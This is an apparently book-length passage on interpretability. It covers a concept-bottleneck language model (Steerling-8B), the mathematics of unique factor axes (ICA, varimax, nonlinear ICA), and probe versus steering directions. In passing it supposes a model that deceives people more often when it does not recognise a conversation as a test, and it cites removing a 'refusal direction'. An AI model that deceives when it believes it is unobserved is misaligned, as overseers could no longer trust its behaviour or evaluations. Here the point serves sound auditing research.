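A language model needs far more concepts than the few dozen used in a bird classifier, because it has to handle almost any subject. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model they trained with over 33,000 named concepts. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked words within blocks of 64 tokens instead of generating text strictly from left to right. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which developed the model, so all the results below are the developers' own measurements.

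Machines did nearly all the labelling. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. Madsen and colleagues clustered similar tags, had the language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. A language model rated these labels on passages held back from training, giving them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

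People rated how well several names fitted the words most strongly associated with each concept. In a small sample of 34 concepts, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the machine-written names suit the clusters of text, but it does not show that the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests.

The labels also leave open which words in a passage express a concept. If k₁, k₂ and so on are the model's scores for a concept at each masked token in a passage, training compares the label with

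1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

which is the probability that the concept appears at least once, treating the tokens as independent. A model can satisfy the label "sports" with a high score on any one of those tokens.

Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its hidden state h, the activations for one token, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of 33,732 learned vectors, one for each named concept. The unknown part û is a similar sum over 101,196 other vectors, which have no labels during training and are meant to capture recurring patterns that the named concepts don't cover. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each candidate word's score is also exactly the sum of contributions from these three parts.

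The sum would be exact even if every name were wrong, because the residual is whatever remains of h after the known and unknown parts are subtracted. Suppose h is (3, 1), the known part is (2, 0) and the unknown part is (0, 1). The residual is then (1, 0). If we replace the named concepts' vectors with random ones that contribute (−1, 4), the residual becomes (4, −4) and the sum is still exact. When the model keeps the residual, the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the split, so the bottleneck by itself removes no information.

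The training losses therefore have to determine what each part of the split represents. Besides the concept loss, one loss trains the unknown part to capture what the labelled concepts leave out, and another penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also dropped the residual at random, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later.

Madsen and colleagues measured the result after the main training run, after a shorter run with more mathematics and code, and after training the model to follow instructions.

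| Measure | Main run | Shorter run | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from known and unknown parts together | .851 | .876 | .893 |
| Match between concept vectors and their names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

On the first measure, the residual's share fell from about 15 percent to about 11 percent. But the measure combines the known and unknown parts, so much of the remaining 89.3 percent of the output could come from the 101,196 unlabelled vectors rather than from named concepts.

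The shares also compare absolute sizes, which can hide cancellation. If the known part adds 5 to a word's score, the unknown part subtracts 5, and the residual adds 1, the first two parts together get a share of 10/11, or about .91. Yet they cancel out, and the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

The overlap between known and unknown parts rose sharply with instruction training and ended higher than at either earlier stage, so the separation was worst in the version that people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the user's messages and the assistant's replies can be about quite different things.

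### The cost of the bottleneck

Designers have long worried that forcing a model to use human concepts makes it less capable, and that larger models might lose more. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without named concepts, using widely varying amounts of computing power. They found that adding concepts changed the rate of improvement by a small, fixed amount. With more computing power, the concept scores became more accurate, the known and unknown parts overlapped less, the residual's share fell, and the concept vectors matched their names better.

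They then used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the predicted 2.61. The share of output from the known and unknown parts was .876 against a predicted .915, and the match with names was 3.77 against a predicted 3.87. Overlap was 1.55 against a predicted 2.16, although this was before instruction training. The results support the claim that named concepts remain workable in larger models, but they give weaker support for extrapolating much further, because the fits to the small models often left it unclear where each measure would level off.

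Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 percent for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts lowered Steerling-8B's score.

Madsen and colleagues estimated one part of that drop in performance more directly by training a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, whose output layer received only the known and unknown parts, without the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely of four continuations of a passage, levelled off at about .31, compared with .36 for the same model with a residual. Guessing would give .25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Its loss on ordinary text was also worse throughout training. The known and unknown parts had a share of 1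 by definition, but the developers judged the drop in performance too large and kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

Even with about 135,000 concept vectors available, a small model performed much better when it could also use information that none of them captured. Part of this difference may arise because the developers had compressed the unknown vectors to save memory, so that their sum could vary in only 256 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. When they removed this compression in another test, the share of the known and unknown parts rose from about .80 to .90. Nobody has shown how a full-sized model would perform without a residual.

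### What an assigned place guarantees

Assigning each concept its own vector solves some of the problems that factor analysts and SAE users face. Researchers know in advance which vector is assigned to "Mediterranean cuisine", and can calculate how much that vector contributed to a particular word. If Guide Labs retrained the model, the new version would have the same concepts with the same numbering.

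The assignment is a convention, though, and a model follows it only as far as training rewards it. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the annotated ones before they reached the output layer, to discourage leakage. The match between vectors and names rose to about 3.7 out of 5 when they kept doing this half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out early. The model's ability to predict text hardly changed, so a model can predict text about as well with concepts that fit their names much less closely. However, Steerling-8B kept its match of about 3.8 after its developers phased out the replacement late in training, so the convention can last once a model has learned it.

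The developers also had to train the model to respond to steering. After the main training run, they added concept vectors to the model's activations to make it write about those concepts. Steering worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The developers then trained the model to raise a concept's score when someone adds its vector, and to favour words associated with that concept. Steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model. This training makes the vectors more useful as controls, but it also makes successful steering weaker evidence that the model already used them to represent those concepts.

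None of this guarantees that a component means only what its label says. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a component labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Their method would correctly calculate the component's effect on the output, but the label would still describe the component incompletely. Limiting each component to information about its label, as Almudévar and colleagues propose, would remove the information about gender unless gender and sports always went together in the training data. For example, if webbed feet and water always appeared together in training photographs of birds, a component labelled "webbed feet" that detected water would match the labels perfectly and incur no penalty.

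People could look for such mistakes in a small set of concepts, but they could not review 33,732 with the same care. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build small bottlenecks by choosing features from an SAE and then naming them, which leaves a few dozen names for a person to review. They warn that the model may rely on even a well-named concept for the wrong reason.

A component can also match its label perfectly while the model keeps a second version of the concept elsewhere. The penalty on overlap in Steerling-8B is meant to prevent this, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if a known value is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and an unknown value is its square, their covariance is zero even though the known value determines the unknown one. A person could then turn the named concept down while the unknown part still carried much of the same information.

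Steerling-8B's labels also pose a difficulty for safety auditors because most of them describe what a text is about. About 33,600 of its concepts concern content, roughly 80 concern tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and only 8 belong to a category the developers call alignment-relevant. A label for deception as a topic would not reliably identify deceptive answers, since a deceptive answer may never mention deception and a passage about deception may not deceive anyone. Someone who wanted to assign a place to the model's own intention to mislead would need training examples in which they already knew whether the model had that intention.

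## Conditions under which the axes are mathematically unique

Steerling-8B's developers used labels to assign each concept a location. Researchers who have only test scores or activations need something in the data to single out the axes. In the four-test example, the psychologist used only the correlations between tests, which were not enough to do this. The scores themselves contain more information, unless the factors behind them follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

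Suppose verbal and numerical ability are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we plot every pupil as a point with the two abilities as coordinates, the density of pupils at (z₁, z₂) is proportional to

exp(−½(z₁² + z₂²))

The joint density of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and nobody could tell from it which way the axes originally ran. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the same argument for any number of factors. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the individual scores contain no further information about the axes.

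James Clerk Maxwell published a theorem in 1860 stating that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) relies on this theorem. If independent factors have any other distribution, their joint distribution contains some information about the directions of their axes.

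### Kurtosis at different angles

Kurtosis is a convenient measure of that trace. For a variable s with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis κ is the average of s⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally very large, and negative for one whose magnitude is always close to its typical value.

Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, with the same κ, and look at them along an axis at angle θ:

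y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ

The variance of y is 1 at every angle, so variances and correlations give no clue to the original axes. The average of y⁴ does. When we expand it, the terms with odd powers average to zero, which leaves

(κ + 3)cos⁴θ + 6cos²θ sin²θ + (κ + 3)sin⁴θ

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the 3 that we have to subtract equals 3cos⁴θ + 6cos²θ sin²θ + 3sin⁴θ. The excess kurtosis of y is therefore

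κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Sources | On a true axis | At 22.5° | At 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero nine times in ten, otherwise +√10 or −√10 | 7 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| Always +1 or −1, equally often | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, excess kurtosis is furthest from zero along the true axes and half as large midway between them, so measuring it at every angle identifies the axes up to order and sign. In the Gaussian row, it is the same at every angle and so can't be used to identify the axes.

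Mixing more independent sources brings the result closer to Gaussian. If the sources have equal variance and each has excess kurtosis κ, an equal mix of k of them has excess kurtosis κ/k. In a space with thousands of sources, the projection onto a random direction therefore looks almost perfectly Gaussian, even if every source is far from Gaussian.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to find the original directions in any number of dimensions. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined it as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components of the data as independent as possible.

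Analysts usually begin by whitening the data, which means recombining and rescaling the variables until they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. After that, the correlations provide no further information, and only a rotation remains to be found. Analysts find it by rotating the axes until the components are as far from Gaussian as possible. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example in which ICA separates four noisy-looking signals into the four quite different signals that produced them.

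The theorem behind ICA assumes that the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible. The sources are then unique up to order, sign and scale. Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s, but it became well known only with Comon's paper. If two sources are Gaussian, the data still determine the plane they span but not the axes within it.

Independence is a strong requirement. ICA whitens the data, so the components it returns are always uncorrelated. It could not recover verbal and numerical abilities that correlate at .47, however non-Gaussian they were.

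### A proof for varimax

Psychologists had been using a similar method, varimax, since 1958 without a theorem to justify it. Varimax adds up fourth powers, so for the two sources above it maximises a quantity that depends on the angle only through κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). The maximum is on the true axes when κ is positive. If κ is negative, as with sources that are always +1 or −1, varimax turns the axes 45 degrees away from the true ones, the largest possible error.

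Rohe and Zeng require each factor to have a kurtosis above 3 (positive excess kurtosis). They assume that the factors are independent and that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under these conditions and with unlimited data, varimax recovers the true factors up to order and sign. They also prove that, with noisy data, the estimates converge on the true factors as the data table grows.

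Rohe and Zeng then connect the condition on kurtosis to Thurstone's simple structure. If a factor is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases, but not in all of them, its kurtosis must be above 3 whatever its other values are, so sparsity can replace the condition on kurtosis. In 1947 Thurstone wrote that the conditions for a unique simple structure "need to be investigated", and offered his five criteria as probably sufficient. He told analysts to plot the factors in pairs and look for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the centre. When the points filled a circle evenly, he thought no position of the axes would be convincing. Rohe and Zeng interpret his plots as an informal check for non-Gaussian factors.

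Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. Plots of the leading components show streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotates the streaks onto the axes. High kurtosis doesn't prove that there is a factor behind a component, however, because a handful of outliers can also produce heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng had to discard twelve of the first fifty components because a few unusual articles dominated them.

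The proof supports Thurstone's intuition but does not settle his dispute with Spearman. The sparsity can be in the people's factor scores or in the tests' loadings. If abilities are roughly normal in the population, only the loadings can reveal the axes. The theorem assumes the loadings are random draws from a distribution, but psychologists choose their tests. The battery of word problems and preference questionnaires described earlier would produce streaks along the general and contrast axes.

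Varimax can also miss a sparse solution slightly, even with perfect data. Suppose three tests have true loadings of (.8, 0), (0, .8) and (.6, .3) on two uncorrelated factors. Varimax turns the axes by about 2.4 degrees towards the third test, so the two zeros become −.03 and .03. Testing more people would not remove this error, because it depends only on the true loadings. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that many traditional rotation methods have such a bias. The bias can be as large as the sampling error, which rules out valid confidence intervals. A fourth test with loadings of (.3, .6) would cancel the tilt in this example, which suggests why the bias can fade as the number of tests grows.

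The recovery theorem also gives less assurance when there are many factors or when the factors are nearly Gaussian. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, gives conditions under which varimax works or fails in these cases, but does not determine the exact boundary between success and failure.

Cui and colleagues propose a replacement that avoids the bias for many sparse tables and allows the factors to correlate. It needs enough tests that each load on only one factor. Moran and Aragam describe a simple condition of this kind, in which every factor has at least two "anchor features", which are observed variables that depend on that factor alone. Under some additional assumptions, this condition makes the loadings unique even for Gaussian factors, and analysts need not know in advance which variables are the anchors.

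In the four-test example, this condition selects the correlated abilities as the unique answer. But the four tests cannot show whether the condition is true, because the uncorrelated abilities fit equally well.

### Nonlinear mixing

All these results assume that the factors combine linearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can take any form, there are always infinitely many sets of independent factors that fit the data.

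Independence alone does not make the axes unique if the factors can be nonlinear functions of the data. For example, height and weight are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so height and relative weight are independent factors. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. The original measurements can be recovered exactly from either pair, and independence gives no reason to prefer one. Requiring the factors to be non-Gaussian does not help either, because we can transform any continuous variable to have whatever distribution we like.

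Machine learning researchers met this problem when they tried to train networks to find the separate causes of variation in images, such as an object's colour, size and position. They call a representation disentangled if changing one of these causes changes only one coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone.

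They start with any set of independent, continuous factors and construct another set that has the same distribution but is completely mixed up with the first:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values, using a rotation in which every new value depends on every old one.
4. Convert the results back to percentiles, and then to the original scales.

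Suppose colour and size are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1, and one image has a colour of .84 and a size of .50. The corresponding Gaussian values are 1 and 0. Taking their sum and difference and dividing each by √2 gives .71 and .71, which convert back to .76 and .76. Changing only the colour changes both new numbers. Across all images, the new factors are also independent and uniform. A program that draws images from colour and size could draw the same images from the new factors if it first converted them back to colour and size. We therefore could not tell from any number of images which pair was the original.

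Linear ICA can recover the axes of independent, uniformly distributed variables because they are not Gaussian. Nonlinear stretching makes the axes ambiguous again, because it can convert any continuous variables into Gaussian ones, which can then be rotated without changing their joint distribution.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have. A training method might favour the original factors over scrambled versions of them. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random starts for each combination. They knew the true factors in each image, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

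The choice of method accounted for 37 percent of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together accounted for 59 percent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Because of the random start, a run with poor settings often beat one with good settings. The researchers also looked for a way to identify good runs without using the true factors, and found none. When settings that scored well on one set of images were used on another, they matched or beat random settings only 59.3 percent of the time, even with the same measure of success.

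The experiment shows that a method can make its coordinates look independent without finding the factors that produced the data. It used small networks and simple images, so it cannot rule out that large language models have helpful tendencies of their own.

### Side information

Observing another variable that changes the factors' distributions can restore uniqueness. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources, mixed by an unknown rotation, are recorded during two periods. In the first period, both sources have variance 1, and the cloud of points is round. In the second, one source has variance 4, which stretches the cloud along that source's axis. Anyone who knows which points belong to which period can find the axes.

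A change in the averages alone would not have made the axes unique. If the first source's average had risen by 2 and its variance had stayed the same, the second cloud would also be round, but in a different place. An analyst could describe the move as a rise in one source, or rotate the axes and describe it as a smaller rise in both.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that side information u, such as the time of a recording or a class label, can make the axes unique even when the mixing is nonlinear. The main assumptions are that the factors are independent once u is known, that different factor values never produce the same noise-free data, and that u changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways. If u can change both the mean and the variance of each of n Gaussian factors, it must take at least 2n + 1 suitably different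 values, so five factors require at least 11.

Under some smoothness conditions, the factors are then unique up to their order and a separate transformation of each one's scale. This transformation may stretch the scale unevenly, so a rise from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as a rise from 2 to 3. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation remains undetermined, as in the example.

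Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 time segments. The recovered factors correlated above .95 on average with the true ones, while three comparable methods that did not use the segment labels failed to find them. The researchers later withdrew a claim that the theorem also covers discrete data, after finding an error in the proof. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that such results do not show how many examples practitioners need.

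A class label used in this way only has to divide the data into groups in which the factors behave differently. It does not have to name any of the factors, and it does not show what a recovered factor means.

### Applications to trained networks

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for natural axes in the activations of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. They took the activations for a large set of photographs, found the principal components and scaled them to equal variance. They then measured how far the components' kurtosis was from a Gaussian's and the highest varimax score any rotation could achieve.

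For comparison, the researchers rotated each photograph's vector at random, independently of the others. This preserves the vectors' lengths but destroys any preferred direction. The original vectors differed clearly from the rotated ones in both kurtosis and varimax. When the researchers gave CLIP images of pure noise instead, the differences were well within what chance would produce (p = .62 for kurtosis and .81 for varimax).

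This is good evidence that CLIP's activations for photographs have preferred directions, which is more than most studies of concept directions establish. Zhao and colleagues then use varimax to find those directions. Their proof that varimax finds the right ones assumes that the concepts are independent and have a kurtosis above 3, but the test checks neither assumption. Its first measure ignores the sign of the excess kurtosis, so it also counts light tails as structure.

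Varimax can misplace the axes when the data form a pair of equal clusters, which is one of the paper's own examples of structure. If the clusters lie at +1 and −1 on one axis, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 around them, the excess kurtosis along that axis is −0.5. In two dimensions, varimax would then place its axes at 45 degrees to the line that separates the clusters. The plot of real photographs does show radial streaks, which suggests that heavy tails are common in CLIP, but independence is still an assumption.

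*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies the older method, ICA, to a million activations from each layer of three small language models, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The components were further from Gaussian than either random directions or the directions in published SAEs. This is weak evidence that the components are real, because ICA chooses them for being non-Gaussian. The SAE directions were also much less Gaussian than random ones, which is more interesting because SAE training rewards sparse reconstruction and does not aim for this property directly.

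Liu and Han therefore measured non-Gaussianity. The uniqueness theorem also requires independent sources, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies exactly. ICA can return no more components than a layer has dimensions, but under the superposition hypothesis, networks have more features than that. Liu and Han also divided every activation vector by its length to make the calculation stable. If the original activations were a linear mixture of independent sources, the divided ones generally would not be, because a large value for one source would shrink all the others.

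The calculation did not always converge. On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of 12 layers by the usual standard, which requires every component to stop moving. Dividing the activations by their length raised this to 8 layers, and accepting a layer once 95 percent of its components had stopped raised it to 10. A better algorithm might have made the remaining components converge. They may instead lie in planes where no direction is clearly the least Gaussian, in which case they would have no unique axes.

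The components were still competitive with SAEs when a classifier predicted a concept from a few of them, and did better than published SAEs when researchers changed a small or medium number of them to affect one concept and leave others alone. Liu and Han also found that the least Gaussian directions tended to need less surrounding text to become active, which makes them easier to explain. Concepts such as deception usually depend on a lot of context, so searching for the least Gaussian directions may favour simpler concepts.

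Some uniqueness results apply only to a subspace, not to the axes within it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how a language model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their mathematical model, each task is a list of weights w = Uβ, where the columns of U span a concept subspace shared by all tasks and β gives the task's position in it. As with activations, rotating the axes inside the subspace changes none of the answers. They proved that the subspace itself is unique if the covariance of the inputs is known and the tasks differ enough to span the subspace. For each task, the average product of input and answer equals the covariance matrix times Uβ, so multiplying by the inverse of that matrix gives Uβ. The vectors recovered from enough different tasks then span the subspace.

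They then tested whether Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, has a subspace that works this way. They spoiled the examples in prompts about factual relations, which lowered the model's accuracy, and then copied in part of the activations from a run with the intact prompt. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, while copying everything outside it restored none.

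The experiment supports the idea that a small subspace carries the task information. It does not test the proof's assumptions, which concern linear tasks and Gaussian inputs, and Tang and colleagues present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. An auditor could measure the total activity in such a subspace, since rotating the axes within it does not change the total. To attribute that activity to one concept, the auditor would need a further assumption. For example, if β had independent, heavy-tailed entries across many tasks, ICA could in principle find the axes.

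### Unique axes and human concepts

A rule can make axes unique without making them meaningful. Moran and Aragam describe an old rule for uncorrelated factors under which the first test may load only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. This gives one solution for each order of the tests, but the solution depends on the order. If we list vocabulary first and arithmetic second, vocabulary loads .825 and 0 on the two factors, and arithmetic loads .39 and .73. If we list arithmetic first, the two tests swap loadings.

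Independence and sparsity are better assumptions because they could be true of the process that produced the data. But none of the theorems makes any assumption about human labels, so none can show that a recovered axis matches a human concept. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds the "true" factors, meaning the independent variables that generated the data in their model.

Mathematically unique axes can differ from the concept someone is looking for. Suppose a designer draws rectangles, choosing width and height independently. If the logarithms of width and height are not Gaussian, ICA applied to logarithms of the measurements will recover width and height. If the designer instead chooses area and proportions independently, ICA applied to the same kinds of measurement will recover area and proportions. People have words for all four quantities, and the answer is unique in each case, but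 which pair ICA recovers depends on how the designer varied the rectangles.

ICA returns only uncorrelated components, so it cannot return both of two concepts that are correlated in the texts researchers run through a language model. For example, deception and test recognition will be correlated in a model's transcripts if the model deceives people more often when it does not classify a conversation as a test.

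## Whether human labels fix a direction

Human labels specify which distinction to look for, and none of the uniqueness theorems includes that information. Suppose a researcher records the activations for 500 honest answers and 500 dishonest ones, then draws a line from the average activation for honest answers to the average for dishonest ones. Rotating the activation space turns the line along with all 1,000 points, so each answer keeps the same value along the line. The labels fix the direction relative to the data, whereas in the factor model a psychologist could rotate the axes without moving the data.

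The researcher still has to choose a rule for turning labelled examples into a direction. Two common choices, the difference of means and the best linear classifier, can give considerably different directions.

### Reading a concept and producing it

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and there are two equally large classes of examples, one without the concept and one with it. The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0) respectively, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together.

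The second number has the same average in both classes, so by itself it is useless for detecting the concept. But it shares most of its variation with the first number, and a classifier can use it to subtract variation that has nothing to do with the concept. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. Here w is proportional to (1, −.8), which is about 39 degrees away from (1, 0).

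| Readout | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | .76 |
| First number minus .8 of the second: (1, −.8) | 1 | .6 | .88 |

Someone who wants to detect the concept should use (1, −.8). Someone who wants to produce it by steering should start with (1, 0), which moves the average example without the concept to the average example with it. Adding (1, −.8) would also lower the second number by .8, which does not happen when the concept is present. To remove the concept, we can delete the part of the activations that lies along (1, 0), which makes the class averages identical. If we delete the part along (1, −.8) instead, another classifier can still tell the classes apart with an AUROC of .63.

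Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the recordings a pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the filter has equally large weights on both sensors, even though the second records no brain signal. A surgeon who assumed that large weights mark the tissue behind a mental function could cut in the wrong place.

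Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a single readout, it is

a = Σₓw / var(wᵀx)

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the two-number example, Σₓw is (.61, 0) and the variance of the readout is .61, so the pattern is (1, 0) again. They prove that each filter has exactly one pattern that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the readout. In the terms of the factor model, patterns are like loadings, and filters are like the weights a psychologist uses to estimate someone's factor score. The proof does not make the filter itself correct, however. A classifier fitted under different assumptions will have its own pattern, which is just as unique.

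A probe's direction also depends on what else the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions are not at right angles. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", a probe has to be perpendicular to the direction for "happy". If "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (.6, .8), the probe for "cat" is (1, −.75). If training had put "happy" at (.6, −.8) instead, the probe would be (1, .75), which is 74 degrees away, even though the direction for "cat" is the same.

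### An inner product that links the two

Researchers often use one vector for several purposes. Yao and colleagues cite a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues used a difference of means in two interventions. In the first, they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In the second, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector's line, so only the line mattered. Both interventions worked, and they presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Removing the part along a line also requires a definition of "perpendicular", which the labels do not provide.

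An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, but there is no reason to prefer it for a language model. In its last step, the model gives each possible next word y a score λᵀγ(y), where λ is the final activation vector and γ(y) is the word's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that multiplying every word's vector by any invertible matrix A, and λ by the transposed inverse of A, leaves every score unchanged. This may greatly change the angles between the word vectors.

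In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose choosing the inner product according to what concepts mean. They look at pairs of words that differ in one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. If the differences between the word vectors all point the same way, that direction works as a probe, because it determines how strongly the activations favour one word in each pair over the other. A steering vector for the concept is a direction in the space of activations, not word vectors, and adding it to the activations should change the odds between "king" and "queen" without changing the odds for unrelated concepts.

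Their inner product makes two concepts perpendicular whenever each can vary freely without the other, like a word's gender and its language. One way to construct it uses C, the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

If g is the probe direction for a concept, the steering direction is C⁻¹g. For example, suppose the covariance matrix C has variances of 1 and a covariance of .8, and the probe directions are (1, 0) for gender and (.8, 1) for language. The ordinary angle between them is 51 degrees, but they are perpendicular under the inner product uᵀC⁻¹v. The steering direction for gender is proportional to (1, −.8). Adding it to the activations changes the relative scores of "king" and "queen" but not those of an English word and its French translation. Adding the probe direction (1, 0) instead would shift language by .8 for every 1 it shifted gender.

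This is an elegant solution for concepts that can be expressed by swapping a word, but few auditors could write pairs of words that differ only in whether the speaker means to mislead. It also applies to the final activations, just before the model chooses a word, and assumes that freely variable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The conversion differs from the one in neuroimaging, which uses the covariance of the activations. The two agree for every concept only if that covariance is proportional to C⁻¹, which training does not guarantee.

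*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the inner product to measure how far pairs of concepts in a model are from perpendicular, and treats large departures as evidence that the concepts are still associated. It therefore tests separation rather than assuming it. Testing seems to be less common than it should be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial share of earlier work assumes the linear representation hypothesis to justify using probes, SAEs and steering vectors.

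In some parts of a network, no fixed inner product is appropriate. Attention layers compare tokens by multiplying two vectors, called a query and a key. We can stretch the queries along one axis and shrink the keys to match without affecting the result, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between queries are not a property of the model's behaviour. (A common way of encoding word order reduces this freedom but generally does not remove it.)

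### The choice of examples

A label such as "happy" defines a direction only in contrast to something else. If the average activations are (1, 0) for happy texts, (0, 0) for neutral ones and (−0.5, 0.8) for sad ones, the direction from neutral to happy is (1, 0) and the direction from sad to happy is (1.5, −0.8). These directions are 28 degrees apart, and a researcher could publish either as "the happiness direction".

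An average can also hide variation between individual examples. Suppose that changing an honest answer into a dishonest one moves the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in half of all cases and to (1, −1) in the other half. A probe can separate the two kinds of answer perfectly using the first coordinate, and the difference of means is (1, 0), but no single pair of answers differs along (1, 0). *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear separability from the stronger claim that activations change in the same direction for every pair of inputs that differ only in the concept. Many studies have established linear separability in modern models, but that is not enough to establish the stronger claim.

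Correlations between concepts cause problems more often. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations and concept B adds (0, 1), with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each number. Each concept is present in half of the examples, and the researcher has labels only for A. The table shows the angle between (1, 0) and the direction each method finds.

| Correlation between A and B | Difference of means | Linear classifier |
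|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| .5 | 27° | 1° |
| .9 | 42° | 9° |
| .99 | 45° | 33° |
| 1 | 45° | 45° |

If the labelled concept A is at all correlated with another concept B, the difference of means includes some of B. The classifier does much better when there are enough examples in which B varies and A does not, because it can then subtract B as noise. The classifier's direction (the filter) can therefore be closer to A than the difference of means (the pattern), which includes whatever is correlated with the label. When A and B are perfectly correlated, neither method can separate them.

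Mueller and colleagues deliberately varied such correlations in a set of 382,459 generated training sentences labelled for four concepts. They repeated some sentences so that, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often. They then measured how well a probe's output correlated with the true labels in two small language models. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation between concepts of about .5 and then fell, though they stayed above the SAEs' scores up to about .9. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, had steady scores even when the correlation between concepts was 1. Its theory assumes that only a few concepts change within a pair, which lets it separate concepts that the examples alone cannot.

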